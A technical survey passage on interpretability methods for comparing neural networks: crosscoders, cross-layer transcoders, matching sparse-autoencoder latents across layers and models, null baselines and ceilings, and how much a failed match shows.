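$$\sum_p \| x_p - \hat{x}_p \|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_p \| d_i^{p} \|$$

where $d_i^p$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ at point $p$, and the length of this vector is its decoder norm. With a single recording point, the crosscoder is an ordinary SAE. Because every point has its own matrices, the networks can differ in width and basis, and a feature's direction can change from layer to layer. The activations must still come from the same stretch of text, so networks with different tokenizers need the alignment described earlier.

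The penalty adds up a latent's decoder norms over all points. An alternative is to join its decoder vectors into one long vector and penalise the length of that vector. Suppose a latent has a norm of 1 at one layer, and training could add a norm of 0.1 at another. The sum would rise from 1 to 1.1, but the length of the long vector would rise only to about 1.005. The sum therefore penalises the small norm about twenty times as much, so training removes it unless it clearly improves the reconstruction. Using the sum makes latents specific to certain layers or networks and keeps the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. When neither property matters, Lindsey and colleagues suggest the alternative, which gives a better trade-off between total error and the number of active latents.

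### Reading depth from decoder norms

A latent's decoder norms show at which layers of each network its activation helps reconstruct the residual stream. The table gives invented norms, scaled so that each latent's largest is 1, for three latents of a crosscoder trained on every layer of S and D. It omits most layers.

| Latent | S after 1 | S after 3 | S after 5 | D after 3 | D after 6 | D after 11 |
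|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Latent 1 is the feature that S writes at layer 2 and D writes at layer 5. Latent 2 is present throughout both networks, as a latent for a single token might be, and latent 3 exists only in D. The researcher did not have to choose a pair of layers to find where each feature occurs.

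If the crosscoder were trained only on the third layer of each network, latent 1 would have a norm of 1.0 in S and 0 in D, so the researcher would class it as exclusive to S. A common measure of exclusivity is the relative decoder norm, which is one network's norm divided by the sum of both. For latent 1 in S, this would be 1.0. With all layers included, comparing the largest norm in each network gives 1.0/1.9 = 0.53, close to the 0.5 of an evenly shared feature. Using the largest norm rather than the total avoids giving the deeper network more weight just because it has more layers.

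Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, explain why decoder norms should track a feature's presence. If a latent is active but its feature is missing at some recording point, a nonzero decoder vector there would add error and increase the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. Their recording points were 32 training snapshots of a Pythia model, all at one middle layer. They used linear probes to check that the norms reflect a feature's strength. Around training step 1,000, most features turned almost perpendicular to their earlier directions, but the crosscoder could still represent each one with a single latent.

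### Results from an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder trained on all layers of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, because it stores a feature that persists across layers only once. However, training a crosscoder takes as much computation as training 18 SAEs that each have as many latents as the whole crosscoder. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice the computation of the separate SAEs to reach the same loss. A crosscoder on S and D would also have 18 recording points, 6 in one network and 12 in the other.

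They tried to reduce the computation by limiting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss changed steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18, so no window size gave an especially good trade-off. Using a window across two networks would also require assuming which layers correspond.

Most latents' decoder vectors peaked in norm at one layer, but their directions varied more. One latent changed direction about as quickly as its norm declined. Another kept a fairly stable direction wherever its norm was substantial, and a third persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. In a random sample of 36 latents, most directions were much more stable than expected by chance but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the norm stayed high. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that later layers do more than passively carry these features along.

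### Features before and after an MLP

To find out which features an MLP creates, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on both the residual stream that the MLP reads and the output it adds to that stream. The encoder reads only the input, but the decoders reconstruct both. The relative decoder norms separated the features into three clear groups: those only in the input, those only in the output, and those in both. The features only in the output are the ones the MLP newly computed.

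Because the encoder takes only the input, a researcher can also trace which earlier features a new feature was computed from. An earlier feature's contribution is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the new feature's encoder vector. For example, one new feature responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs each responded to one such word in particular contexts.

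For the features in both groups, the directions in the input and the output were positively but only weakly correlated on average. This suggests that features drift partly because the MLP adds vectors that point in different directions from the originals. For example, if a feature has length 1 in the stream and the MLP adds a perpendicular vector of length 0.5 whenever the feature is active, the combined vector points about 27 degrees away from the original direction, even though the feature's meaning has not changed.

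A crosscoder can also cover attention. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) trains one on 17 points before and after the attention modules and MLPs of a small story-writing model. If a crosscoder were trained on such points in two networks, a single latent could represent a feature that attention writes in one network and an MLP writes in the other. The latent would have large norms at different components in the two networks. However, reconstruction quality can vary greatly with depth. Replacing activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions recovered over 90 per cent of the model's performance in the first layer but only 13 per cent in the last. Failing to find a feature in a badly reconstructed layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks it.

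### Ten layers from each of three models

Lindsey and colleagues point out that when two models differ greatly, researchers may not know which layers correspond, but can train one crosscoder on many layers of both. They tested this on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size, so each latent had 30 decoder norms. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to describe each latent's norms as a mixture of a few recurring patterns.

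With four patterns, one covered the early layers of all three models and another covered their late layers. In the middle layers, one pattern covered the smallest model and another covered the two larger ones. Lindsey and colleagues think this suggests that qualitatively new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow.

This is stronger evidence of a real difference than a comparison of three middle layers would be, because a feature that had only moved to another depth could have shown large norms at that depth. But the researchers present it as very preliminary and had not yet examined which features caused the split. Sampling ten layers can also miss features, since one that is readable for only three layers of a 40-layer model could fall between two sampled layers. The researchers also chose the number of patterns, and a different number might divide the layers differently.

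This still seems to be the only published crosscoder with separate decoders for many layers of several models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses three neighbouring layers from a base model and its aligned version, but averages them before training the crosscoder, so the decoder norms cannot show which layer holds a feature.

### Cross-layer transcoders

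In the crosscoders described so far, a latent can read from late layers to help rebuild early ones, even though the network computes the early layers first. Lindsey and colleagues also tested a version in which each latent reads from one layer and rebuilds that layer and all later ones. This version needed three to four times as many latents to match the ordinary crosscoder's loss but was slightly more efficient in training.

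A cross-layer transcoder also gives each latent one layer to read from, but it rebuilds only what the MLPs add. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it as follows. If $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the latents assigned to that layer are

$$f_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big( W_e^{\ell}\, x_\ell \big)$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The latents of layer $\ell$ and all earlier layers together rebuild the MLP output $m_\ell$:

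$$\hat{m}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_d^{k \to \ell} f_k$$

Training one dictionary on many layers merges repeated copies of a feature. Suppose the MLP in layer 3 writes a feature, and the MLP in layer 7 reads it and adds more of it. Separate dictionaries would have one latent for the feature at each layer, while a cross-layer transcoder can use a single latent that reads at layer 3 and writes to the MLP outputs of layers 3 and 7.

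The merged description is simpler, but it omits a step in the network's computation. In the network, layer 7 adds to the feature only if the feature is already in the stream, whereas the transcoder fixes the latent's activation at layer 3. If a researcher removed the feature after layer 5, the network's layer 7 would stop adding to it, but the transcoder would still predict the addition. The layer a latent reads from is therefore one where the stream already contains enough information to predict the later outputs. That layer may come before the one that writes the feature, which could make a deep network seem to finish its computation earlier than it does.

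Ameisen and colleagues warn that their replacement model, in which the transcoder takes the place of the MLPs, may use different mechanisms from the original. They trained transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. On prompts that the 18-layer model completed correctly but without high confidence, the largest transcoder's replacement model predicted the same next token half the time. Adding back the reconstruction errors makes the outputs on a given prompt identical, but it does not make the mechanisms identical. To test the mechanisms, they changed a feature in the original model and checked whether other features responded as predicted, which they generally did, with some deviations.

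A researcher could train a separate cross-layer transcoder on each of two networks, match the latents by activation, and compare the layers they read from. This would miss features that only attention writes. It might also miss features in the middle of the network if every layer had the same limit on active latents. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) fixes only the total number of active latents and lets training divide it among the layers, and middle layers end up with a larger share. The three-model experiment also found the largest differences in the middle of the network.

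### What a latent reads and what it rebuilds

Decoder norms describe where a latent writes, but it may read from far fewer layers. To measure this, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, set one layer's input to zero and recorded the average relative change $S_\ell$ in a latent's activation. Their functional coherence is

$$c = \frac{\sum_\ell S_\ell}{\max_\ell S_\ell}$$

which is 1 if the activation depends on one layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight layers in their crosscoders. They also calculated the same ratio with decoder norms. In a standard crosscoder on Pythia-410M, the ratio was over 7 for the norms but only about 2 for functional coherence. The typical latent wrote to nearly every layer but effectively read from about two.

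Demou and colleagues regard the norms as misleading and conclude that crosscoders mostly fail to learn features that span layers. Low functional coherence could also reflect redundancy in the stream. If a feature persists unchanged through eight layers, the encoder can read it at one layer and the decoders can still rebuild it correctly at all eight. The eight layers they used came from the middle of each model, where neighbouring layers share much of their content.

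To fix this, they build the encoder and decoder weights for all layers from a small set of shared factors, and during training they hide each layer's input 5 per cent of the time while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct it. Together, the two changes roughly doubled functional coherence and raised the number of latents in Gemma 2 2B that a language model judged meaningful from 405 to 3,319. But accuracy in classification tests was highest with the shared factors alone, so the latents' greater usefulness for classification does not seem to come from reading more layers.

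With two networks, the difference between reading and writing matters more. If a latent reads almost entirely from network A, its decoder norm in B shows only that B's activations can be predicted from A's. Ognev and colleagues tested whether each of their four models could activate the shared latents on its own. With only one model as input, a standard crosscoder explained 57 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 83 per cent for dedicated SAEs. For Gemma, it explained 23 per cent.

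An alternative, SharedSAE, gives each model its own encoder and decoder. Half of the training steps select the active latents using scores from all four models, normalised so that no model dominates. The other half use scores from one randomly chosen model. Training also requires each model's latents to reconstruct the activations of the other three. With one model as input, SharedSAE explained 80 per cent of the variance, and its latents correlated between models 1.8 times as strongly as latents from separately trained SAEs. Since the training directly rewards agreement, the higher correlation shows that a shared dictionary is possible but not that the models would independently produce the same latents. SharedSAE uses one layer per model. Treating each layer as a separate model would extend it to several layers, but nobody appears to have tried this.

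### False exclusives from the sparsity penalty

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version that a decoder norm of zero does not prove that a feature is absent. The penalty can produce a norm of zero in two ways.

The first is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty removes a weak but real decoder vector. Suppose a latent has activation $f$ and its feature has strength $s$ at some recording point. A decoder vector of length $n$ in the right direction leaves an error of $f^2(s-n)^2$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda f n$. The total is lowest at

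$$n = \max\left(0,\; s - \frac{\lambda}{2f}\right)$$

With $f = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalty subtracts 0.2 from every strength. A feature with strength 1.0 in one network and 0.15 in the other gets norms of 0.8 and 0, so it appears exclusive to the first network.

The same calculation suggests a problem for comparisons across depth, although Minder and colleagues studied only one layer. If a feature builds up and fades over five layers with strengths of 0.15, 0.6, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, its norms will be 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, so it will seem to start one layer late and end one layer early. A network that forms features gradually would lose more layers this way than one that writes them all at once.

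The other fault is latent decoupling, in which two exclusive latents replace one shared latent. A shared latent with activation $f$ and a decoder norm of 1 in each network adds $f(1+1)$ to the penalty. Two exclusive latents, one for each network, with the same activation and norm add $f + f$, which is the same amount, so the penalty does not favor merging them. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind in which the base-model and chat-model decoder vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

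To detect both faults, they take a latent that appears exclusive to the chat model and calculate how much of its decoder vector would best explain each model's activations. The ratio of the base model's amount to the chat model's is near zero if the latent is specific to the chat model and near one if it is equally present in both. They distinguish decoupling from shrinkage by applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its remaining error. Most of the 3,176 latents that appeared exclusive to the chat model failed the test.

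This test looks for the same direction in both models, so it does not work for networks that trained independently. A natural adaptation is to fit a new vector at each layer of the other network. If $f(t)$ is the latent's activation on token $t$ and $x_p(t)$ is the activation vector at point $p$ minus its average, the best-fitting vector is

$$v_p = \frac{\sum_t f(t)\, x_p(t)}{\sum_t f(t)^2}$$

The length of $v_p$ estimates what the decoder norm would be without a penalty or help from other latents. Researchers can calculate it even for layers the crosscoder did not cover. Other features that occur in the same contexts also lengthen $v_p$, so a long vector does not prove that the feature is present. A length near zero at every layer is good evidence that the other network has no direction that tracks the latent.

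Minder and colleagues avoid most false exclusives by replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents across a batch of text. Small decoder norms are then not penalised directly, and two latents for the same feature take up two of the fixed number of places. Almost none of the resulting exclusive latents showed signs of shrinkage or decoupling. They also added exclusive latents to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. Over the first few tokens of a response, the half of the latents with the most extreme norms closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 6 per cent for the other half. With the original penalty, the norms did not predict which latents were important.

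Lindsey and colleagues used the original penalty in their three-model experiment, so some of the apparent difference between the middle layers of small and large models could come from shrinkage or decoupling. Repeating the experiment with BatchTopK would help settle this.

Even with BatchTopK, some features can falsely appear exclusive to one network. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes, notes that a crosscoder can find apparently specific features even when there is no systematic difference. It trains a second crosscoder as a baseline and accepts the first only if it has at least twice as many specific features as the baseline.

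### Competition between shared and exclusive features

Crosscoders can also miss real differences. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty for two models but reduces the error in both. If a latent's benefit outweighs its penalty, sharing it doubles the net gain. Training therefore favours shared latents when the dictionary is too small to hold every feature.

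An exclusive latent has to explain more than a shared one to remain in the dictionary. In comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the difference in frequency with artificial data when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 features. When it had 4,096 latents for 450 features, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often.

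Their repair sets aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, gives each of these the same decoder vector in both models, and reduces the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual level. The shared latents then represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves most of the exclusive latents with a single recognisable meaning. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses this idea to compare an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. For networks with different bases, the two decoder vectors could have equal lengths instead of equal directions.

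The same competition should favour features that persist across layers when a crosscoder covers many layers. The feature that S and D share is readable at three points in S and five in D, so one latent for it reduces the error at eight points. A latent for a feature that exists at a single layer reduces the error at only one point. D also has twice as many recording points as S, so features found only in D would tend to take up more of the dictionary. Recording the same number of layers from each network, as Lindsey and colleagues did, or giving each network the same total weight in the loss would remove the bias towards D but not the bias towards persistent features.

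### Dedicated features for Llama and Qwen

Standard crosscoders do not force latents to be exclusive to one model during training, as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) notes, so researchers judge exclusivity afterwards from decoder norms. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the dictionary before training. Their dedicated feature crosscoder has one group of latents that can read and reconstruct only model A's activations, another for only model B's, and a third for both, so the exclusive latents receive no training signal from the other model.

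They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B using activations from each model's middle layers. They reserved 5 per cent of the 131,072 latents for each model, shared the other 90 per cent, and trained on 100 million aligned pairs of activations with BatchTopK. The latents exclusive to Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and those exclusive to Llama included one for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Qwen latent made the model produce propaganda about the Tiananmen Square protests, and weakening it made the answers more truthful.

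To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a stitch between the two models. They used it to convert a latent's decoder vector to the other model's basis, steered both models at increasing strengths, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so 5 means the effect did not transfer at all. Dedicated latents scored 5 more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder, which had more scores near 1. The ideological latents all scored 5.

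In artificial data with known features, the method's dedicated latents recovered more of the features exclusive to one model, but usually with a higher rate of false positives. The size of each group of exclusive latents is also fixed in advance, so training tends to fill the groups however similar the models are. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most exclusive latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method for finding candidates to test further.

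The results vary between training runs. With three random seeds, the general latent for Chinese Communist Party alignment appeared every time. The one for American exceptionalism appeared in two runs, as did narrower latents for topics such as Taiwan. Crosscoders with only 1 or 3 per cent of latents reserved for each model learned both broad features but missed some of the narrower ones. A feature that is absent from one run may therefore appear with another seed or with more latents reserved for each model.

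### Exclusive, or present at another depth

Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to representations: an exclusive latent in Qwen has no direct linear counterpart in Llama, though Llama may still contain information about the same subject. Their experiments support this claim only at the recorded layers. They do not discuss whether Llama could have the feature at another depth, and their design does not rule this out. If Llama formed the feature a few layers after its recorded layer, the crosscoder would have nothing to match Qwen's feature with and could wrongly label it exclusive. The exclusivity score would not reveal this error if the stitch connected the same two layers.

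This possibility is worth taking seriously. In a second comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken paired layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B, which has 24 layers, with layer 16 of a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B, which has 36. Both are nominally middle layers, but their relative depths are 0.50 and 0.44, a difference of about two layers in the DeepSeek model. The layer maps of Sudakov and colleagues also depart from equal relative depth around the middle of the network, especially when the models differ in depth. Some probes also transferred far better from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B when the two layers were at different relative depths.

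Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B have similar depths, with 32 and 36 layers, and many features persist across enough layers that a shift of a few would not hide them. A depth difference is probably less likely to hide broad features, such as the one for Chinese Communist Party alignment, than narrow ones that are readable at only a few layers.

A researcher could test this without a new crosscoder by recording the exclusive Qwen latent's activations and calculating $v_p$ at all 32 layers of Llama. If the vector is short at the recorded layer but long several layers later, the researcher could then train an SAE at that later layer and look for a latent that responds to the same text. Repeating the steering test with stitches to several Llama layers would add causal evidence, except at layers near the end of the network.

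## Judging what a match or a miss shows

A search over all layers always returns a best candidate for a feature, even if the other network lacks it. To interpret the candidate's score, a researcher needs to know how high unrelated features score in the same search, which is the chance level. The researcher also needs the ceiling, which is how high a feature scores against the same network or a retrained copy of it. Even with both numbers, failing to find a match is often weak evidence that the other network lacks the feature.

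### How the chance level grows with the search

Two unrelated latents rarely have a correlation of exactly zero. Over $n$ independent samples, the correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. If a search computes $N$ such correlations, and they are independent and roughly normal, the highest is about

$$\rho_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n}}$$

With 10,000 effective samples, the best match expected by chance in one layer of 24,576 latents is about 0.045. Searching 24 such layers raises the number of latents, $N$, to 589,824 and the best chance match to about 0.052, an increase of 15 per cent. The increase is small because the best chance match depends on $N$ only through its logarithm.

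SAE latents do not meet the formula's conditions because they are sparse. Suppose each latent is active on 10 random tokens out of a million independent ones, always with the same strength. The formula gives a chance level of 0.0045 for one layer. But two such latents correlate at about 0.1 if they share one active token, and a given latent will share one by chance with about 2.5 of the 24,576 latents in a layer. The true chance level is therefore about 0.1, more than 20 times the formula's value. If activation strengths vary and the shared token is by far the strongest for both latents, the correlation can come close to 1.

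Correlations among tokens and among latents also affect the strength of chance matches. Tokens from the same document are dependent, which lowers the effective $n$ and makes chance matches stronger. Latents in neighbouring layers are often copies of each other, so 24 layers contain fewer than 24 times as many independent candidates as one layer, and the best chance match is weaker than it would be if all the latents were independent. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) show that the highest correlation a search through many variables finds in pure noise has a distribution that depends on the unknown correlations among the variables. They estimate that distribution by resampling. For SAE latents, the simplest solution is to rerun the whole search on data that cannot contain real matches.

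### Searches on a null

For the basic null, the researcher shuffles the texts so that network A's activations on one text are paired with network B's activations on a different text, then repeats the search over all layers and records each latent's best score. The researcher should keep each text whole and use the same shuffle for every layer of B, to preserve the dependence among tokens and layers. The researcher can then group the latents by how often they are active and set each group's threshold at the score that only 1 per cent of its latents exceed in the null search. Rarely active latents will get higher thresholds than frequently active ones.

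Some latents match even after the shuffle. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found neurons that respond to a token's position in the text. Two such neurons still match when the texts differ, unless the researcher also shifts each text by a random number of tokens.

A match score above the shuffled-text baseline shows only that two latents are related, so a latent for Estonia and one for the Baltic region would easily pass. Other null baselines test for other kinds of false matches.

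| Null | What the researcher replaces | What a higher real score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled texts | The pairing of texts between the networks | Accidental overlap among many candidates |
| Random mixtures | Each layer's units, by random combinations of them | A match that any direction in the layer would give |
| Untrained network | One network's trained weights | A match that comes from the text alone |
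| Random pairings | The partners that the search chose | A group score that any pairs would reach |

For each neuron in a GPT-2 model, Gurnee's team searched every layer of four retrained copies for the neuron that correlated most strongly with it over 100 million tokens. They then replaced each layer's neurons with random mixtures of those neurons, repeated the search, and subtracted the second correlation from the first. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference was above 0.5. If a neuron matches a random mixture as well as it matches any real neuron, the match shows that the other layer carries the information, but not that a particular neuron represents it.

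An SAE with random directions can serve the same purpose for latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose encoder or decoder vectors stayed at or near their random starting values. These SAEs did almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for classification from a few latents. If a latent in A matches a latent in such an SAE on B as well as it matches one in a fully trained SAE on B, the match is little evidence about the features B learned.

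A researcher also needs the untrained network for comparison. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated interpretability scores do not separate learned latents from those that only reflect the text.

### Scores that rise with depth and width

The same problem affects scores for whole layers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the size of two networks can raise their similarity even when they have nothing in common. Researchers who don't know which layers correspond often report the highest score over all pairs of layers. With $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers there are $M = L_A L_B$ pairs, and under fairly general conditions the expected maximum for unrelated networks is at most

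$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\ln M}$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ describes its spread and $C$ is a constant. Going from two 12-layer networks to two 48-layer networks raises the second term by about 25 per cent. Width adds to the problem. For CKA, the chance score grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples, so wide networks look more alike on the same texts. The chance score for mutual nearest neighbours is $k/(n-1)$, regardless of width.

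Their correction applies the null to the maximum itself:

1. Shuffle the samples of one network, using the same shuffle for all its layers.
2. Recompute every pair of layers and keep the highest score.
3. Repeat this, for example 200 times, and find the value $\tau$ that marks the top 5 per cent of the shuffled scores and the real one together.
4. Rescale the real maximum $T$ so that $\tau$ becomes zero and a perfect score stays at one:

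$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{T - \tau}{1 - \tau}\right)$$

In simulations with unrelated random layers, the raw maximum was clearly higher with 128 layers than with 2, while the corrected score stayed stable. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum did not remove the inflation, so the order of these steps matters in an all-layer search too.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that as networks become more capable, they become more alike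 in which inputs they place close together, but not in their overall geometry.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) accept the correction but dispute this conclusion. For each network, they joined all the inputs into one tree with the shortest total length, then compared which inputs were linked in different networks' trees. Agreement on these links, which span the whole set of inputs, still rose with ability after correction. It weakened when they also required the distances to match, both among close neighbours and across the tree. In their view, networks converge on which inputs are related, at any scale.

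Given these results, mutual nearest neighbours is a safer score than CKA or SVCCA for comparing different pairs of networks. The results cast less doubt on Chen and colleagues' use of SVCCA to choose a layer within one pair of models, because the widths and the number of samples were the same for every candidate layer. Wolfram and Schein ran a block bootstrap on their layer matrices to test whether high scores cluster near the diagonal, which is a separate question.

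### The ceiling from retrained SAEs and networks

A match rate of 40 per cent would be poor if a retrained copy of the same network reached 90 per cent, but excellent if the copy reached only 42. The SAEs may cause most of the shortfall from a perfect score, as they did between Pythia and Mamba, where retraining only the SAEs lowered the average score to 0.81.

SAEs can vary far more than this. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same match by encoder vectors as by decoder vectors, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. Only about 30 per cent of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent between SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on an MLP in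 Pythia-160M. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear meanings, so a single SAE probably misses many real features.

The ceiling depends heavily on the size of the dictionary. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), 93 per cent of latents matched between retrained SAEs with 15 latents each. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the figure fell from 92 per cent with 512 latents to 87 per cent with 4,096 and 55 per cent with 32,768, although the largest SAEs also had twice as many active latents per input.

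The amount of training data also affects how many latents match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million activations. Under Paulo and Belrose's criterion, one type of SAE shared 2 per cent of its latents with the reference after 5 million activations, 17 per cent after 25 million and 29 per cent after 50 million. Its reconstructions were close to the reference long before its latents were, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has trained enough for its features to be compared.

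Shared starting weights can also make a ceiling too high. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. They think the success of SAE Match, which Balagansky and colleagues tested on those SAEs, probably depends on this shared seed. For a fair ceiling, the researcher should train the SAEs from different seeds, with the same width, sparsity and data as in the main comparison, and search the same number of layers.

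An average ceiling doesn't show how widely latents differ. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared, using a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The average rate was about 0.75, but most latents reappeared in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them.

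This suggests filtering out latents in network A that don't reappear when the researcher retrains A's SAE, because their absence from B's SAE is uninformative. A miss means more for a latent that reappears nearly every time. The filter does exclude some real structure, because the unstable latents together spanned much the same subspace in each SAE. The SAEs seem to divide that subspace along different directions.

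Retraining SAEs with different seeds may also reduce uncertainty more than adding text. Suvorikova and colleagues compared five SAEs on a small story-writing model and measured how much their disagreement differed between texts about animals and texts about families. The choice of SAE seeds gave this difference a standard error of 0.0038, while the choice of documents gave it one of 0.0018. The SAEs disagreed more on the family texts, so the null, the ceiling and the real comparison should all use the same kind of text.

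### When matched latents have the same effect

Suvorikova and colleagues relate the similarity of two latents' activations to the similarity of their effects. If the output changes in proportion to a latent's contribution, the similarity of two latents' effects is

$$s_{\text{effect}} = \rho_{\text{act}} \cdot \cos\big(J d_i,\, J d_j\big)$$

where $\rho_{\text{act}}$ is their activation similarity, $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their decoder vectors, and $J$ converts a change in the activations into a change in the output. A cosine is at most 1, so the effects can't be more similar than the activations. They can be much less similar, or even opposite. The calculation extends to two language models with the same vocabulary if each has its own $J$. Real networks are not linear, so the limit is only approximate.

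Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured effects directly in two vision networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution at one layer, then separately removed the contribution of its match in a retrained SAE, and compared the resulting changes $\delta$ and $\delta'$ in the network's output over 500 images:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \| \delta' - \delta \|^2}{\sum \| \delta \|^2}$$

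A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25, a limit that Li set before measuring the three main settings. The pass rate was 12 per cent at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41 per cent at layer 11 of SigLIP and 70 per cent at layer 11 of DINOv2 with half as many latents. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder vectors.

The same error at the layer itself shows why so many good-looking matches fail. If $c$ is the cosine of the decoder vectors, $\rho$ is the activation similarity and $r$ is the ratio of the latents' overall activation strengths, the error equals

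$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

When the strengths are equal, a pair with both similarities at 0.9 has an error of 0.38 and fails, while a pair with both at 0.95 has an error of 0.195 and passes. This error predicted the outcome at the output for almost 99 per cent of pairs or more, so researchers comparing SAEs on the same network can use it as a first check that takes little compute.

Replacing the single matched latent with a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE raised the number of passing pairs only slightly, from 1,790 to 1,852 of 2,560 in the best setting. This result could still be consistent with the reproducible subspaces that Gerasimov's team found in GPT-2. The two studies used different networks, and two SAEs can cover the same region of activation space even if no combination of one SAE's latents reproduces a particular latent of the other on every input.

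Li's results come from one network at a time, so they limit how much agreement we can expect from causal comparisons between networks. If only 12 per cent of removals carry over between two SAEs on the same layer, a similar figure between two language models would not show that the models work differently.

### How much a miss should count

The value of a miss depends on how likely the search was to find the feature if it was there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature present in network B is readable in the layer the researcher searches with probability 0.4. B's SAE has a latent for it with probability 0.7, and that latent passes the match threshold with probability 0.8. The chance of missing the feature is

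$$1 - 0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.78$$

The search finds no match 99 per cent of the time when the feature is absent and 78 per cent of the time when it is present. A miss therefore favours absence by only 0.99 / 0.78, or about 1.3 to 1.

Searching all layers raises the first probability to, say, 0.95. More candidates also mean more false matches, here 5 per cent.

| Search | Chance of a miss if present | Chance of a miss if absent | A miss favours absence by | A match favours presence by |
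|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1.3 to 1 | 22 to 1 |
| All layers | 0.47 | 0.95 | 2.0 to 1 | 11 to 1 |

Searching all layers instead of one makes a miss more informative and a match less informative, but a miss does not settle the question in either case. A researcher who initially thought the feature equally likely to be present or absent would put the probability of absence at 56 per cent after a miss in one layer and 67 per cent after a miss in all layers. If 80 per cent of such features are shared, the probability of absence is only 34 per cent after a miss in all layers.

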